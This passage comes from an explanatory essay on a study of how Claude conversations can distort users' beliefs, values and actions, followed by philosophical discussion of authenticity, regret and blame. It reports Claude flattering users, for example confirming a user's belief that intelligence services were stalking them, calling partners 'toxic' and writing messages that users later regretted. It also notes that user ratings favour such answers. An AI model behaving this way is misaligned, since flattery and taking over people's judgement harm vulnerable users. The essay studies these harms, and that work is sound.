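| Potential to distort actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
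| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI completely | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild cases of each distortion were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The potential for distortion tended to rise as each amplifying factor became more severe. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

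Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily, such as by answering "CONFIRMED" to a user who thought intelligence services were stalking them. Its value judgements were typically verdicts on someone's character, such as calling a partner "toxic". To guide users' actions, it wrote complete messages for them to send. In most of these conversations, users had asked for the verdict or the message, and they seldom pushed back.

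The severe rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are also uncertain. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error could still mean rating a moderate case as severe, or the reverse. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, those errors alone would exceed the reported severe rate for actions. Sharma and colleagues say that the method doesn't give high-precision estimates.

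In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the conversations that the model flagged as having moderate or severe potential for each of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training models to win such ratings might therefore encourage disempowering answers. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer, and found that choosing the replies it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because different people were leaving ratings.

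### Why potential is not harm

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user really values or what she does after the chat ends, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation could distort her judgement. They compare the conversation to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her health. Such a visit always has the potential to disempower the patient, but whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

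They separate disempowerment from deference for a similar reason. Children rightly defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. Deference disempowers a person only if it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that conflict with her values. Losing a skill isn't enough to disempower her either, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is.

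This distinction is sensible, but it means the study doesn't measure whether people's beliefs are their own, because its condition on beliefs concerns only accuracy. The voter's belief is disempowering if she works out a false date from the city's records by herself, but not if she blindly accepts a true one from the chatbot. Authenticity is a condition only for values and actions. Even there, the severe rating for value judgements is based on how completely a user hands over moral judgement, so the figure of 1 in 2,100 shows how often people do this, not how often they end up with values that aren't theirs.

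About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, in some cases acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. About 1 in 5,600 contained evidence of a distorted action. Users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found no such evidence for value judgements.

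### Whether regret is a good test

"It wasn't me" sounds like a direct report that the belief was not one's own, and Zagzebski's theory gives some support for taking it seriously. She argues that our only test of whether a belief is true is whether it survives our conscientious reflection, now and in the future. A belief that a person later regrets has failed that test.

Zagzebski's test is for truth. She sees nothing wrong with changing one's mind in response to new evidence, and someone who does so needn't conclude that the old belief wasn't their own. People also regret messages they wrote without help, especially when the reply is angry. If 10% of the messages people send from AI drafts were inauthentic, and people regretted 30% of those and 10% of the rest, only a quarter of the regretted messages would be inauthentic (0.03 out of 0.12).

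Regret also fails to reveal the worst cases, because a person who fully believes something false sees no reason to regret it. Most users who adopted a distorted belief kept believing it, and Anthropic reports that they continued to rate their conversations favourably. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions. The researchers could also detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

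A better test is whether the belief survives learning how one came to hold it. The voter might learn that the chatbot's list left out the schoolchildren, or that the chatbot agrees with most of what its users say. If she thinks it over and still opposes the rent cap, she has a good claim to call the view her own. If she drops it, she held it only because she didn't know where it came from. She can apply this test before she votes, because it doesn't depend on whether things turn out badly. It isn't perfect, because a stubborn person will keep any belief whatever she learns about its origin, and because somebody has to know about the omission.

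### Who answers for a false belief

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the voter that the cap covers renewed leases. She tells a neighbour, who renews an expensive lease because of it. The chatbot can't be blamed in any useful sense, but the voter, the company and perhaps the neighbour could be.

Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, argue that a researcher who outsources work to AI is no less responsible for mistakes in the final product. They add that the group that designed, marketed and sold the technology may sometimes share the responsibility. They are discussing research done with enhancements such as brain implants, but the point also applies to a doctor or lawyer who uses a chatbot. Someone who signs a report vouches for everything in it, including what came from an AI.

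Coeckelbergh gives a reason to be more lenient. If people can be morally responsible only when they have some control over their beliefs, then an environment that makes beliefs harder to revise may make people less responsible for them. Simion's distinction between kinds of obstruction helps to decide when this excuse holds. Someone locked in a car can't save a drowning child and isn't to blame, unless she locked herself in to avoid having to. Similarly, Simion thinks that a person who forms beliefs in an environment she knows to be full of misinformation is to blame for choosing to inquire there.

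A voter who has read that chatbots make mistakes about local law is in a milder version of that position. How much blame she deserves depends on what she had reason to suspect, how easily she could have checked and what was at stake. She could have checked with a ten-minute call to the housing office, and the neighbour was about to sign a lease. If she had only been curious about the rule and told nobody, her failure to check would hardly matter.

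The company's share depends on other things, such as whether it knew the chatbot was unreliable on local law and whether it warned users. Buijsman and colleagues recall the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots didn't know what was failing or how to correct it. People recognised this as a serious design error that training and engineering should have prevented. A chatbot that cites a real section of the housing code but misstates it in a confident tone puts its user in a somewhat similar position, though unlike the pilots, she has time to check what the section says.

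Blaming one party more doesn't have to mean blaming another less. The company can be seriously at fault for the chatbot's false answer without making the voter any less careless for passing it on unchecked. She is less to blame if a careful person would also have missed the error, because then she wasn't careless.

The voter can also change what she is answerable for by how she words a claim. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini argues, in the collection that Matheson and Lougheed introduce, that the value of autonomy depends on other people treating a person as answerable for her beliefs, and so as an informant instead of a mere source of information. If the voter tells her neighbour "renewals are covered", she invites him to rely on her. If she says "the chatbot told me that renewals are covered, but I haven't checked", he knows he would be relying on the chatbot and can call the housing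 office himself.
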